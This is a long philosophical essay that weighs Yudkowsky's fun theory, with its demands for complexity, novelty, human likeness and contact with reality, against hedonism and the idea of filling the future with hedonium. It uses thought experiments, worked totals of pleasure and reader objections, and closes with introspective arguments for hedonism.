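# Must a valuable future be complex and human-like, or is the total of pleasure enough?

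## The question and the terms it needs

Fun theory is an account by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, of what would make very long lives with very advanced technology worth living. He holds that such lives need challenge, novelty, real relationships and discovery as well as pleasant feeling. Hedonism is the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself for a being, and pain the only thing bad in itself. The two views rarely conflict in ordinary life, because friendship and discovery usually bring pleasure. They conflict over the far future, when people might have enormous resources and be able to produce pleasure directly.

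Suppose that a civilization can use the matter and energy of a thousand stars in one of two ways. In one future, it supports people who learn, compose music, quarrel, raise children and explore, with much pleasure and some pain. In the other, it turns the same matter into identical minds that feel unbroken bliss but are too simple to think about anything. Such matter is usually called hedonium, or orgasmium, which means matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of resource. Most people who imagine hedonium think of it as uniform. On LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of this debate, it is described as a homogeneous substance with limited consciousness.

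Both sides of the argument care about happiness. Yudkowsky even doubts that anything could be valuable without experience. In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* he considers a screensaver that draws beautiful pictures nobody will ever see, and decides that he would not value it. So the disagreement is over whether good experience is enough. A hedonist can ask how the hedonium future could be worse if it holds more pleasure and less pain, and for whom. Many people still feel that something is missing from it, and infer that happiness cannot be the only thing of ultimate value. That inference will not persuade anyone who lacks the feeling. One reader of Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) replied that he saw no reason not to collapse into orgasmium, at least once people had met their other obligations, such as preventing suffering elsewhere.

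Yudkowsky wrote most of the fun theory essays in December 2008 and January 2009. According to LessWrong's *Fun Theory*, they answer, among other objections, George Orwell's complaint that writers cannot describe a heaven or utopia where anyone would want to live, and the prediction that very long lives would end in boredom. In 2011 Yudkowsky made a related argument to AI researchers in a conference paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*. He argued that no simple design would ensure a good outcome from a superintelligent system, and that its designers should have it learn human values in detail. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* later asked more broadly how many of the futures that humanity could reach, if it survives, would achieve most of the possible value. A hedonist and a fun theorist could both answer "very few" while having very different futures in mind.

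### Good in itself, and the hedonistic total

A thing is good in itself if it has worth apart from anything it causes or prevents, and good as a means if it has worth because of its effects. Something bad in itself can be good as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* gives the example of a bite, whose pain may be useful if it keeps the victim away from worse bites later. Other things are good in both ways, such as relief from a headache that also lets a person get on with some work.

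On the simplest version of hedonism, friendship and knowledge matter only for the pleasure they contain or lead to. A hedonist may therefore highly value the friendships in the future of rich lives, while regarding them as one way among others of producing pleasure.

Hedonism about welfare is a claim about what is good for a single being, and it leaves open how to compare outcomes that contain different beings. According to total utilitarianism, the better outcome is the one with more welfare, added up over everyone who ever lives. A person can hold either view without the other. A hedonist might rank outcomes by average welfare, and a total utilitarian might count friendship as part of welfare. The case for filling the universe with hedonium depends on both views and on the factual premise that simple bliss yields more pleasure from the same resources than complex lives do.

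Put together, the two views rank futures by their hedonistic total, which is all pleasure minus all pain, summed over every mind and every moment:

$$H=\sum_i \int h_i(t)\,dt$$

Here $h_i(t)$ is the hedonic level of mind $i$ at time $t$, positive when the mind feels pleasure and negative when it feels pain. The integral adds up that level over one life, and the sum adds the totals for all lives.

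Suppose a world contains only two people, Ada and Ben, whose lives are very short. Ada lives for ten hours. Her level of pleasure climbs steadily from 0 to 6 over the first eight hours, as she works out a proof, and then she has a toothache at level −3 for the last two. The climb contributes ½ × 8 × 6 = 24 and the toothache 2 × (−3) = −6, so her life adds 18. Ben lives for four hours at a constant level of 5, doing nothing in particular, so his life adds 4 × 5 = 20. The total is 38. If an exact copy of Ben replaced Ada, the total would rise to 40, so the second world would be better by this measure. The proof affects the total only through the pleasure Ada took in it, and the total would be the same whether or not the second Ben's life repeated the first's.

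The formula assumes that pleasures and pains fit on one scale, with a fixed zero, and that the scale holds across different minds. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, listed six dimensions of a pleasure's value, including its certainty, its nearness and its tendency to bring further pleasures. Only intensity and duration seem to bear on what a pleasure is worth in itself, and those are the two quantities in the integral. But hedonists disagree about what pleasure is. Some think that all pleasures share a hedonic tone, a felt pleasantness that varies in strength, in which case $h$ measures that strength. Others find no feeling common to quenching a bad thirst, solving a hard problem and reminiscing with friends by a fire. A third view is that pleasure is an attitude towards something, such as delight in the day. Those who add that this attitude need not involve any feeling must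 explain what its intensity would be.

Yudkowsky allows that different kinds of happiness might be measured on separate scales, with no way to convert between them. He rightly treats this as a separate issue from whether happiness is all that matters. The lack of a conversion would still make the formula awkward to use. It is easy to add up the bliss in a region that contains only one kind, but hard to compare that bliss with the mixed pleasures of a city.

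### Four claims inside fun theory

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) briefly describes the civilization he hopes for. Its sentient beings enjoy their experiences, which are varied and tied to something beyond a series of pleasant inner states. A hedonist also wants the sentience and the enjoyment. The other two conditions, together with Yudkowsky's remarks elsewhere about complexity and human values, amount to four claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

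*Complex content* is the claim that a valuable future must itself contain intricate things, such as minds, works and relationships with many interacting parts. Yudkowsky says he values a life "complicated enough to be challenging and aesthetic", and that he means the actual complications. We can test this claim alone by imagining people much like us who spend their days swimming, eating fruit and lying in the sun together. Their pleasures are real and vary from day to day, but nothing about them is intricate. Anyone who thinks this future could be as good as any other rejects complex content.

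*Variety* is the claim that repeating an experience adds less value than having a new one, or adds none. Yudkowsky has a fairly demanding standard for what counts as new. Playing one level of a video game forever would be repetition even if the pixels changed shade each time, because the player would learn nothing. He wants what he calls complex novelty, which is experience that teaches something not already covered by what the person has learned. The test case for variety is a future in which one elaborate human life, with true friends and useful work, is copied exactly around every star, so that only variety is missing.

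*Human likeness* is the claim that the minds in a valuable future, or their values, must resemble ours. Yudkowsky says that he would welcome beings who look nothing like him and pursue goals he could never understand. But he also says that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" (metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people revise their morals). He supports this largely by arguing that valuable things appear only where someone who values them works to bring them about. A hedonist can accept that, since hedonium would also have to be made by someone who valued it. The argument leaves open whether the resulting minds must be like ours, and on that question Yudkowsky requires less than the quoted phrase suggests. He writes that we might even want to be friends with an alien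 species that had independently evolved sympathy, boredom and consciousness.

*Contact with reality* is the claim that a feeling has its full worth only if it has an external referent, a real thing that the feeling is about. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that keeps feeling it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover, or helped a friend, but has done none of these things. If every person lived in a private illusion of this kind, however intricate and varied, the future would lack only contact with reality.

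Hedonium, as people usually imagine it, fails on all four counts, so someone who dislikes the thought of it can't tell from that dislike alone which of the four claims they believe.

### Complexity of value and complexity of content

In his essay collection *Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky calls the theory "part of the complexity of value thesis". Complexity of value is the claim that what humans value cannot be stated in a short rule. This claim is about the length of a description, so it does not imply complexity of content, which is a claim about what the future contains.

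Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an encyclopedia article on AI alignment, makes the idea of length precise. Suppose programmers had to write down an AI's goals completely, and the AI could not consult humans afterwards. Algorithmic complexity, or Kolmogorov complexity, measures how much information those goals would have to contain for the AI to do the right thing. It is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. According to Arbital, the shortest adequate statement of human values is long.

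Arbital's main example is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake. It includes life and consciousness, health, pleasure, happiness, knowledge and wisdom, beauty, virtue, love and friendship, a fair distribution of goods, achievement, freedom, self-expression, security, adventure, and the esteem of others. Arbital argues against shortening the list by treating some items only as means to others, such as freedom as a means to happiness. It grants that a little more freedom may be a good way to make a person slightly happier, but argues that an agent with great power and no concern except happiness would not bother with freedom. It would make a large number of brains and set each to maximum happiness. If that outcome leaves out something good, freedom was on the list in its own right.

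A hedonist denies that the outcome leaves out anything good. Frankena's list is decent evidence about what people value, and a hedonist can accept that while holding that people mistake reliable sources of pleasure for further goods. Arbital also argues that most strings of a thousand bytes have no much shorter description, so we should expect most attempts to reduce human values to a simple principle to fail. I would not put much weight on this argument, because human values are not a string picked at random. Arbital itself says that the thesis cannot be definitely established without first settling what moral claims are about.

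Even if Frankena's whole list belongs in the account of value, the future could still be simple. The LessWrong post *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* describes an alien who has all the values of a typical human but also wants to fill the universe with orgasmium, and wants this far more than everything else combined. He behaves much like anyone else while this is out of his reach. But if he gives his values to a superintelligent AI, the universe becomes almost uniform, even though his values take longer to state in full than ours.

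Humans may be a little like the alien. The same post points out that most human desires do not grow with the resources available, since a person can use only so many friends or so much esteem. Perhaps only a few values could use a galaxy's worth of resources. If the values on Frankena's list simply add together, those few will determine what most of the universe looks like, and if pleasure is one of them, most of it might be hedonium. The argument fails if values multiply, so that, for instance, pleasure without friendship is worth nothing in any quantity.

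A simple instruction can also produce a complex world. "Make as many different kinds of living thing as you can" is short, but a world that followed it would be highly varied. Similarly, a few lines of code will print the digits of pi for as long as the computer runs, and the digits never settle into a repeating cycle. The complexity of an instruction and the complexity of its result need different measures. The digits of pi have low algorithmic complexity because a short program prints them, so when fun theorists ask for complex content they must mean something else, such as many different parts related in many different ways.

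Hedonism may not be a short rule either. The phrase "maximize pleasure" is short, but a machine that acted on it would need to know which arrangements of matter feel pleasure, and how much. In an Arbital example, a programmer tries to explain worthwhile happiness to an AI. The AI first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards. After some correction it proposes a human brain with a wire in the pleasure center, and after more correction a human in a perfect simulation. The programmer rejects that too, because the relationships in it are not real. A hedonist would have stopped correcting the AI earlier, perhaps at the wire, but would still have to say whether the tiny algorithms feel anything, and nobody has a short physical test for that. If no such test exists, hedonism could be correct and its full statement could be very long, but the future it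 recommends could still be the same small mind repeated many times.

Fragility of value is the further claim that leaving out a single component of human value can remove nearly all the worth of a future. In Arbital's illustration, an AI with 950 bytes of a thousand-byte definition of value might achieve none of the value, rather than the 95 percent one would have hoped for. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* describes a mind that has almost all of our values but no boredom, and so replays one highly optimized experience until the end of time. It also describes an agent that makes genuine discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them. Hedonists will agree with him about the second example, since a universe without experience has a hedonistic total of zero. They would judge the first only by how good the repeated experience feels.

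## The case for complexity and novelty

Few of the heavens and utopias people have described sound like places where anyone would want to spend a long time. Fun theory starts from this failure, which Yudkowsky traces to a few ordinary mistakes. *Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun* (2008) says that people imagine the moment of hearing the good news, when they ought to imagine a typical day ten years later. *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), which condenses the essays into advice, gives the example of a poor, tired peasant who is delighted to hear that he need never work again and that there is gold in the streets, but who may be less delighted two months later. People also fill their heavens with things they think they should enjoy, such as singing hymns. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky complains that authors who want to show how well the world would run under their favourite politics make it comforting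 and safe. He expects a much better future to unsettle us, just as parts of our own world would horrify Benjamin Franklin.

A hedonist could accept everything so far. Boredom is unpleasant, so a dull heaven would contain little pleasure in total, and a hedonist who had to keep people happy for ten thousand years would want the same advice. But a civilization able to build a heaven could probably also make its inhabitants incapable of boredom. A *Book Review* of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the remaining worry that the inhabitants might feel happy and full of meaning, but that these feelings might still be mistaken and contemptible. So fun theory has to show that a life without challenge or novelty is a poor one even when the person living it is content. Yudkowsky's essays mix arguments for that claim with practical advice about keeping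 people interested, and a hedonist only needs to answer the arguments.

### Challenge

*High Challenge* (2008) begins with the prediction that machines will one day do all the work, including engineering and other intellectual labour, and that people won't be bored because they will have excellent computer games. But games take effort too, so somebody will write a program that plays the hard parts. Having one programmer make the game harder while another makes it easier is wasteful, so if players only want gold and experience points, the game should simply be easy. Yudkowsky follows this reasoning until a person is looking forever at a screen that reads "YOU WIN", and adds that someone may build a robot to do that as well.

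He concludes that we should clear away low-quality work to make room for high-quality work, not try to eliminate work altogether. He also thinks an achievable goal is a poor candidate for the meaning of a very long life, because one day you will have achieved it. Such a life needs goals that are good to pursue as well as good to reach. He describes such goals as valuing "4D states", meaning the whole course of events through time, whereas a "3D state" is how the world stands at one moment.

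Some goals are rightly 3D, concerned with the outcome rather than the process of reaching it. Suppose you have worked for twenty years on a cure for cancer, learning new skills and making friends along the way, and an alien superintelligence offers to sell you a cure for thirty dollars. Yudkowsky says you should take it, because the suffering of even one patient outweighs any fun you might have had solving the problem. But curing cancer can't occupy a galactic civilization forever.

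One reader objected that the brain stores memories physically, so a complete description of the present already includes the past that the 4D valuation was supposed to add. This doesn't quite work, because memories can be false. Two runners could stand at a finish line in identical physical condition, both remembering a hard race, even though a machine had assembled one of them a second earlier. Only someone who cares about the running, and not just the runners' present state, can distinguish the two cases.

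The distinction does little to weaken hedonism, however. Hedonists also value 4D states, because they sum pleasure over time, and adding to that total need never end. Yudkowsky sees this gap and asks why the valuable process should not be passive experience, "like the Buddhist Heaven". He replies that he is not sure how to make such a mind, since even the idle thoughts of someone lying in bed come from brain areas that evolved to solve problems. He declines to guess how much of a brain could be removed without losing the pleasure. His main answer is that he, as a human being, does not want to become a passive experiencer or a happy blob.

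He illustrates this preference with a race. It matters that the other racers are real, that you have a real chance of losing, that your own skill and willpower carry you along the track, and that a conscious being is there to experience it. If an outside power has arranged for you to win, you may enjoy the race just as much, but on this view you have lost much of what made it worth running.

### How much novelty is there?

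A day later Yudkowsky published *Complex Novelty*, which opens with a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer, a person who exists as software, has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. At random intervals, a program called his exoself gives him a new vocation. Just before woodwork, he studied higher mathematics and proved several important results in group theory. Before that he wrote over three hundred comic operas, and earlier still he studied the human brain for sixty-seven years. He found each vocation completely engrossing at the time.

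Yudkowsky calls the passage horrifying. Peer is neither suffering nor bored, so his case tests fun theory far better than a dull heaven does. Yudkowsky says he could see himself carving one table leg if there was something non-obvious to learn from it. But the latest leg teaches Peer nothing that the earlier ones had not, and a mind that changes so little "is scarcely experiencing time". He argues that if Peer is going to alter himself to love this, he might as well alter himself to love tic-tac-toe, or to lie on a pillow having fantastic orgasms. Hedonists will accept the comparison but see nothing wrong with any of the three.

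Yudkowsky also reads the story as implying that Peer has run out of better things to do. One reader pointed out that the exoself chooses tasks at random, so Peer may have moved from harder work to table legs by chance. Still, people who lived for a million years might run out of better things to do, and most of the essay is about whether they would.

The answer depends on what counts as new, and Yudkowsky measures novelty by how much there is to learn. Someone who has never seen a Rubik's Cube can learn a great deal from it. They may discover operators, which are sequences of moves that make a limited change with few side effects, or parity, which explains why some positions are impossible to reach. A second scrambled cube may still be hard enough to be fun, but it won't bring the same shock. A larger cube, or even a four-dimensional one, probably teaches nothing as fundamental. Learning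 is enjoyable, but because "you can't have the same stroke of genius twice", it also uses up what there is to enjoy.

Greater intelligence uses up novelty faster, but it also makes more of it available. Novelty runs out faster because a more intelligent mind sees sooner that two problems are the same. If that were the only effect, Peer should make himself less intelligent, so that every table leg would be a new challenge. But Yudkowsky doubts that a chimpanzee could solve a Rubik's Cube at all, let alone understand parity. The problems that suit a given mind lie between the trivial and the impossible. As the mind learns, some problems become too easy to be interesting, while others that were out of reach become merely very difficult. For example, it is easier to invent group theory after solving the cube.

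To see which effect wins, let $F(N)$ be the number of distinct lessons available to a mind of size $N$, and let $r(N)$ be the number it uses up in a year. The supply then lasts

$$T(N)=\frac{F(N)}{r(N)}$$

years. Yudkowsky notes that the number of problems a mind can represent grows like $2^N$, and that only a small part of these will be fun. He argues that even if the fun part grows only like $N^2$, there will be far more of it than anyone could get through.

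Yudkowsky doesn't estimate $r$, so he hasn't shown that becoming cleverer makes a mind's supply of lessons last longer. Suppose a mind has 10,000 lessons available and learns 100 a year, so that its supply lasts a century. Doubling its size would give it 40,000 lessons. If it also learned twice as fast, the supply would last 200 years. But if its speed grew with the cube of its size, it would learn 800 lessons a year and run out in 50 years.

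He may not need to, because his main claim is that a mind will want to move up to the next level long before it has exhausted the current one. To support this, he asks how long you would have to stay human to collect every distinct lesson in history from science, stories, games, plots and love affairs. Probably no single human brain could hold them all without falling apart. He expects some sadness in having to become cleverer and leave most of a level unexplored. But *31 Laws of Fun* also says that people should not become cleverer too quickly, because they need time to absorb the intelligence they have gained.

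All this would only delay the end if the number of deep insights were limited. A mind might collect every idea as good as parity, then all the lesser ones, and be left to enjoy only trivial discoveries, such as that 845 times 109 is 92,105. Yudkowsky replies using the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a finite table of rules. It has a fixed number of states, which measures the size of the table. Some machines stop and others run forever. The Busy Beaver number BB(N) is the largest number of steps that a machine with N states can run from a blank tape and still stop. When Yudkowsky wrote, mathematicians had proved that the first four values were 1, 6, 21 and 107. They believed the fifth was 47,176,870 and knew the sixth was at least about $2.5\times10^{2879}$.

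No program can compute BB(N) for every N. If one could, we could tell whether any given machine will ever stop by running it for BB(N) steps, because a machine still running after that would run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can settle this question. So no finite theory can predict all the Busy Beaver numbers, and the record-holding machines must keep behaving in ways that earlier discoveries did not cover. Yudkowsky suggests that, given infinite time, a mind could keep finding insights that do not reduce to previous ones or to any summary of them. He calls the argument suggestive but not conclusive.

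The argument's weak point is the word "deep". Yudkowsky calls an insight deep when it makes many later problems easier. But a fact that follows from nothing we know, like the outcome of a long series of coin tosses, may also be useless for learning anything else. The Busy Beaver numbers guarantee an endless supply of facts that no theory covers, but those facts might not be deep in Yudkowsky's sense. He anticipates a milder version of this complaint, from someone who would not find it exciting to study slightly larger Turing machines forever. He answers that he has dealt only with the supply of novelty, and that a good life needs other things too.

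One reader could not see why solving the nth arbitrary mathematical problem was any better than turning the nth table leg. The same reader expected that people would one day be able to copy insights directly from one brain to another, after which discoveries would have to be new to everybody and anyone who chose to learn the slow way would be pretending. Yudkowsky's later list does include a relevant law, that telling people truths they have not yet worked out does not always help them. This suggests that a civilization that took fun theory seriously would sometimes let people stay ignorant for their own good.

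### What may repeat

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* proposes that we look for novelty at a middle level and accept repetition above and below it. The middle level includes activities such as carving table legs or playing one level of a video game. The lower level consists of processes such as breathing and cell division, which support everything else we do but offer so few possibilities that we couldn't avoid repeating them. Nobody wants to be bored by breathing, although it involves the same motions for decades. The higher level includes thinking and valuing conscious beings, which can stay the same for a whole life because they leave room for an immense range of particular thoughts and people.

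Yudkowsky illustrates the upper limit with a conscious chess program that can't see its own workings. It meets new opponents and positions, and never feels that it is doing the same thing twice. Once it can watch its own code run, it sees itself call the same position evaluator and sorting routine over and over, and every game looks alike. Yudkowsky admits to a small fear, which he calls unreasonable, that fully understanding intelligence would do this to him. He replies that a mind able to edit itself could reasonably choose not to be bored by such repetition, or stop perceiving it.

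But Peer's exoself has done something very similar for table legs. Yudkowsky can allow one edit and condemn the other only by appealing to how much variety each leaves possible. A person can reach endlessly different conclusions by always reasoning in the same way, but can't get the same variety from always carving table legs. That difference is plausible, but it justifies treating the edits differently only to someone who already thinks that variety matters.

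A reader offered a simpler rule: we don't get bored with what we do only as a means to something else. Players of a Mario game rarely tire of jumping, because they are thinking about where they want to go. The rule explains why we don't tire of breathing or the mechanics of thought, without referring to levels. But it describes when people do feel bored, while Yudkowsky says he is mainly asking how boredom should work in the long run. He expects the brain's present boredom circuits to respond to cruder signals, such as surprise and effort. The middle-level principle also presupposes an answer to the further question of whether a repeated experience is worth less than a new one.

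### Senses, agency, consequences and other minds

Besides novelty, *31 Laws of Fun* says that a good world fully engages people's senses and bodies as well as their brains. Such a world either resembles the savanna of our ancestors more than a windowless office, or has people who have changed to suit different but equally complicated surroundings.

Several laws concern agency. Yudkowsky wants people to do interesting things with their own brains and bodies, or with tools they understand how to build, and to grow stronger over time. He also wants them to plan their own futures rather than be the pawns of more powerful beings. In *Free to Optimize* he warns that even well-meaning, powerful helpers can undermine this, either by helping so much that a good outcome no longer depends on a person's own choices, or by being trusted so much that people stop using their own strength. He suggests that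 the designers of a good world could start by choosing good, stable rules that are the same for everyone, and then leave individual lives alone.

Actions should also have lasting consequences. Yudkowsky says that one excellent video game after another does not make a life story, however complex each game is. A reader replied that Yudkowsky was wrongly assuming nothing carries over from one virtual experience to the next, since players can learn from their games, talk about them and compete in them. That seems right, and it suggests that the real requirement is continuity, which some games provide.

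Yudkowsky appeals most directly to complexity in his laws about other people. Brains are among the most complicated things in the world, so other people are among the most complicated things we deal with, and we deal with them partly through sympathy. He therefore opposes anything that reduces people's need for one another. For example, he thinks that offering people artificially perfect romantic partners would move human life in the wrong direction by making it simpler. He also wants people to care about things outside themselves, such as their families, truth, freedom and common projects.

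One way to tell which of these laws conflict with hedonism is to ask whether the reason for each law would disappear if people's emotions changed. On the law about the senses, Yudkowsky allows that changed people could thrive in other surroundings. Similarly, he says that because most people dislike being overshadowed by vastly superior minds, we should either keep such minds off the human playing field or change people so that it doesn't bother them. A hedonist can accept both points. But Yudkowsky's objection to an outside puppet master would survive any such change. In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, he says that manipulation would affect his judgment of how well humanity had done with its future even if nobody knew about it.

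### Why happiness might be one value among many

That 2007 essay begins with a conversation in which Yudkowsky and the futurist Greg Stock surprised each other. Stock had predicted that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery, and would be so much more fun that the real thing could not compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would therefore make sure never to take them.

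Yudkowsky argues against the idea that people want only happiness. Happiness need not be our reason for doing something, even though we tend to do things that make us happy. If he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing, he feels less pain and can keep writing, and he may value both. For all value to reduce to happiness, happiness would have to be the only consequence that matters in any of our decisions, which he calls "a tough standard to meet". He adds that it would then be hard to explain how we could care about other people's happiness for their sake, and not just for the good feeling it gives us.

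He thinks a scientific discovery has full value only if it is genuine and someone takes joy in it. His ultimate values include art, science, love, lust, freedom and friendship, and he is content not to reduce the list further.

This is a good argument against the view that happiness is all anyone wants. But a hedonist can accept that Yudkowsky sincerely wants real discoveries and still deny that they are good for him in themselves. To show that they are, Yudkowsky needs his wider view of ethics. In *Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun* he holds that human values have no supernatural source and that no external authority decides what the future should be like, so it makes sense to try to understand what we want. Much of the disagreement is about whether what is good depends on what people want. If it does, Yudkowsky's refusal of the pill is strong evidence about value, provided it survives reflection.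 Someone who thinks pleasure is good whatever anybody wants will take the refusal as evidence only of what Yudkowsky wants.

Evolution may explain why we want so many things. Natural selection favours whatever helps an organism to reproduce, but it gave people many separate emotions, each of which tended to serve reproduction in the conditions of the time, rather than a single overriding desire to reproduce. People now pursue the objects of these emotions for their own sake. For example, they enjoy sex even when they use birth control. Yudkowsky calls values with this origin "godshatter".

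An agent that does not know the best way to get what it wants has to divide its effort between exploring new options and exploiting the best one found so far, much as someone new in town can try a different restaurant each week or keep returning to the best of them. Yudkowsky believes that boredom may have evolved to make us explore, but he thinks that an efficient agent would manage without it. He imagines a machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It would do a lot of research at first, cut back as the research became less useful, and then use the best known method over and over. Humans, by contrast, keep wanting novelty even when it brings them no further advantage.

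This account makes it less surprising that humans have many values, and gives a good reason not to expect every intelligent being to share them. It does not show that these values are correct. Yudkowsky agrees, writing in *High Challenge* that human nature is not a justification for anything. It does not favour hedonism either, since our capacity for pleasure presumably evolved too.

### The argument from removal

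*Value is Fragile* uses these ideas to defend the fragility of value. Yudkowsky says that a full defence would take him through three quarters of his earlier posts. Its main steps can be set out briefly:

1. A future with everything humans value except novelty would be nearly worthless.
2. So would a future that lacked only external referents, or one that lacked only consciousness.
3. Therefore an abundance of other good things cannot make up for the complete loss of any of these.
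4. Valuable things appear only where some agent values them and acts to bring them about.
5. Most possible agents would not value all three of these things, or would value something only superficially like them.
6. Therefore a future that is not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human values will very probably contain almost nothing of worth.

The step to the third claim implies something about how values combine. Suppose we score a future from 0 to 1 for each of novelty, contact with reality and conscious enjoyment. Losing all novelty would lower a perfect future's total from 3 to 2 if the values add, but from 1 to 0 if they multiply. Yudkowsky's judgments about the cases fit multiplication much better than addition.

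Multiplication alone does not make value as fragile as Yudkowsky's argument requires, though. A future that scored 0.9 for novelty and 1 for everything else would score 0.9 overall, a small loss. His removal cases eliminate a component entirely, but he concludes that human values must be inherited in detail. He closes some of this gap in *In Praise of Boredom*, where he imagines aliens who get bored, but for whom a slightly different shade of pixel makes a game new. Their desire for novelty is very close to ours, yet from our point of view most of their civilization would do the same thing forever. A small error in the definition of novelty has removed nearly all of it. This is most likely to happen when an agent pursues the faulty definition single-mindedly and has the power to reshape everything around it.

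Of the three cases, hedonists accept the one about consciousness, although Yudkowsky admits that he does not know whether a mind could make discoveries without being conscious. They also share his dislike of a universe full of paperclips, since it contains no pleasure. Yudkowsky calls the future without external referents "boring and repetitive", because the experiences of novelty in it are false. That future lacks both novelty and contact with reality, so we can't tell which loss causes our reaction to it. Philosophers usually test whether contact with reality matters with a thought experiment called the experience machine, in which the false experiences can be as varied as you like.

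The remaining case is the mind that replays one perfect experience until the end of time. Anyone who judges this future nearly worthless has a reason to reject hedonium, but that judgment is the argument's premise, and not everyone shares it. One reader of *Complex Novelty* told Yudkowsky that orgasmium did not horrify him, and that the thought of spending eternity proving theorems that made his life no easier horrified him more. Yudkowsky can explain to such a reader where his own reaction comes from, but the removal argument gives the reader no independent reason to share it.

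Even if every judgment is right, together they show only that each component is necessary. The three components are not enough, because a universe of prisoners whose captors kept inventing new tortures would contain conscious, varied experiences of real events and still be terrible. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that they are enough, and he ends *31 Laws of Fun* by saying that his list is incomplete. He hadn't written about humour, for instance, though he thinks a world without laughter would be sad. The cases also don't show that novelty is good in itself. Perhaps only pleasure adds value, and only when the experience is new.

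### People who want something else

In *Local Ordinances of Fun*, the LessWrong writer Alicorn (2012) went through the laws one by one and found that many did not suit her. She doesn't want to live by her own strength if that means spending fifty years eating bugs on an imitation savanna while she works out how to fire pots. She sings, but she would have to become extremely bored before she whittled a flute, and she doesn't see why she should have to whittle one in order to play. She is happy for other people to live like that but objects to anyone enforcing it. She also dislikes the law that people should not know exactly what improvements the future holds, and asks whether someone will stop a person who wants to plan a predictable life.

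Alicorn's broader objection is that people differ more than any list of laws can allow for. If the designers of a future deny people something because its absence is supposed to make life more fun, some people will want it anyway and will know whom to blame. An obstacle that someone could remove at any moment feels like pointless schoolwork. She doesn't offer a better list, and doubts that any list would satisfy everyone.

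Some of this misreads the laws. As the commenter Robert Miles pointed out, Yudkowsky says only that a good world should be more like the savanna than like a windowless office. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that the laws were never rules for an artificial intelligence to enforce. He took the essays as training in noticing what is wrong with a proposed utopia. He thought Alicorn's complaints supported one of their lessons, that any simple set of rules will produce a list of problems like hers.

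Nesov's reply protects the project, but Alicorn's point about differences between people still applies to the removal argument, which depends on how people react to a future without novelty. She doesn't directly support hedonism, since she wants music, cooking and the freedom to choose, and doesn't say that only pleasure counts. But if people differ this much over surprises and flutes, they may also differ over boredom. The first person to reply to *In Praise of Boredom* asked whether it described the human idea of boredom or only Yudkowsky's. The reader said that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and want a new car mainly for the status. Another reader answered that such lives still change a good deal, and that the same people couldn't bear to repeat a single level of a video game. That is probably true of most people alive now, though it wouldn't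 be true of Peer.

A third reader divided gamers into those who can enjoy Mario Kart thousands of times and those who must have the new Final Fantasy. The second group would need ever more energy for their increasingly complex fun. He proposed splitting the resources equally, so that Final Fantasy players could use up their half quickly while Mario Kart players enjoyed theirs for much longer.

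## The case that only experience counts

Fun theory relies heavily on how people react to imagined futures, and hedonists often admit that these reactions count against them. In *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, Neil Sinhababu agrees with most philosophers that hedonism is counterintuitive. He expects it to keep feeling wrong even to people who accept it, much as an optical illusion looks the same after you know the truth. But he argues that our moral reactions have been wrong so often that we should not trust them here.

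Almost everyone agrees that pleasure is good and pain is bad, but it is harder to show that nothing else is good or bad. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher on whom many later hedonists build, tried to show this by asking his readers to reflect. Knowing a truth or acting freely involves a relation between a conscious mind and something else. In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick separates such relations from the consciousness that accompanies them, and says it seems clear to him that the relations alone have no ultimate value. He also compares this view with the ordinary judgments of mankind. In a passage that G. E. Moore quotes to attack it, Sidgwick says nobody would think it rational to produce beauty in nature that no one could ever contemplate.

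Yudkowsky would agree that beauty no one sees is worthless. But something that is worthless without joy may still make the joy worth more, as he thinks a real discovery does. Moore raised an objection of this kind, and a reader who shares his reaction has no reason to adopt Sidgwick's instead. More recent hedonists have therefore looked for arguments that don't depend on the reader sharing Sidgwick's reaction.

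### Finding the goodness of pleasure by looking inward

Sinhababu starts from what he calls phenomenal introspection, which means attending to an experience and noticing what it is like. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Phenomenal introspection usually gives us true beliefs about our experiences.
2. When we attend to pleasure in this way, we find that it is good.
3. Therefore we have good reason to believe that our own pleasure is good.
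4. Other people's pleasure is the same kind of experience as ours.
5. Therefore their pleasure is good too.

Introspection can be mistaken, especially about fine details, but so can eyesight. Sinhababu points out that even Eric Schwitzgebel, a leading sceptic about introspection, concedes that we can tell whether we are in serious pain. To support the second premise, he compares pleasure with looking at a lemon. You can notice that a pleasant taste is good in the same way that you notice the yellow is bright. When he occasionally doubts this, he eats or drinks something nice and is convinced again. *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* likens the method to Galileo's use of the telescope. The telescope had proved reliable about distant things on earth, so people had reason to believe what it showed them about Jupiter.

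Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, makes the stronger claim that feeling good is what "good in itself" means. She imagines a scientist who lists every quality found in human experience, including colours, sounds and smells. Two qualities remain that the scientist can describe only as "good" and "bad". According to Rawlette, if we had never felt these two qualities, we would have no idea what it means for something to be worth having in itself.

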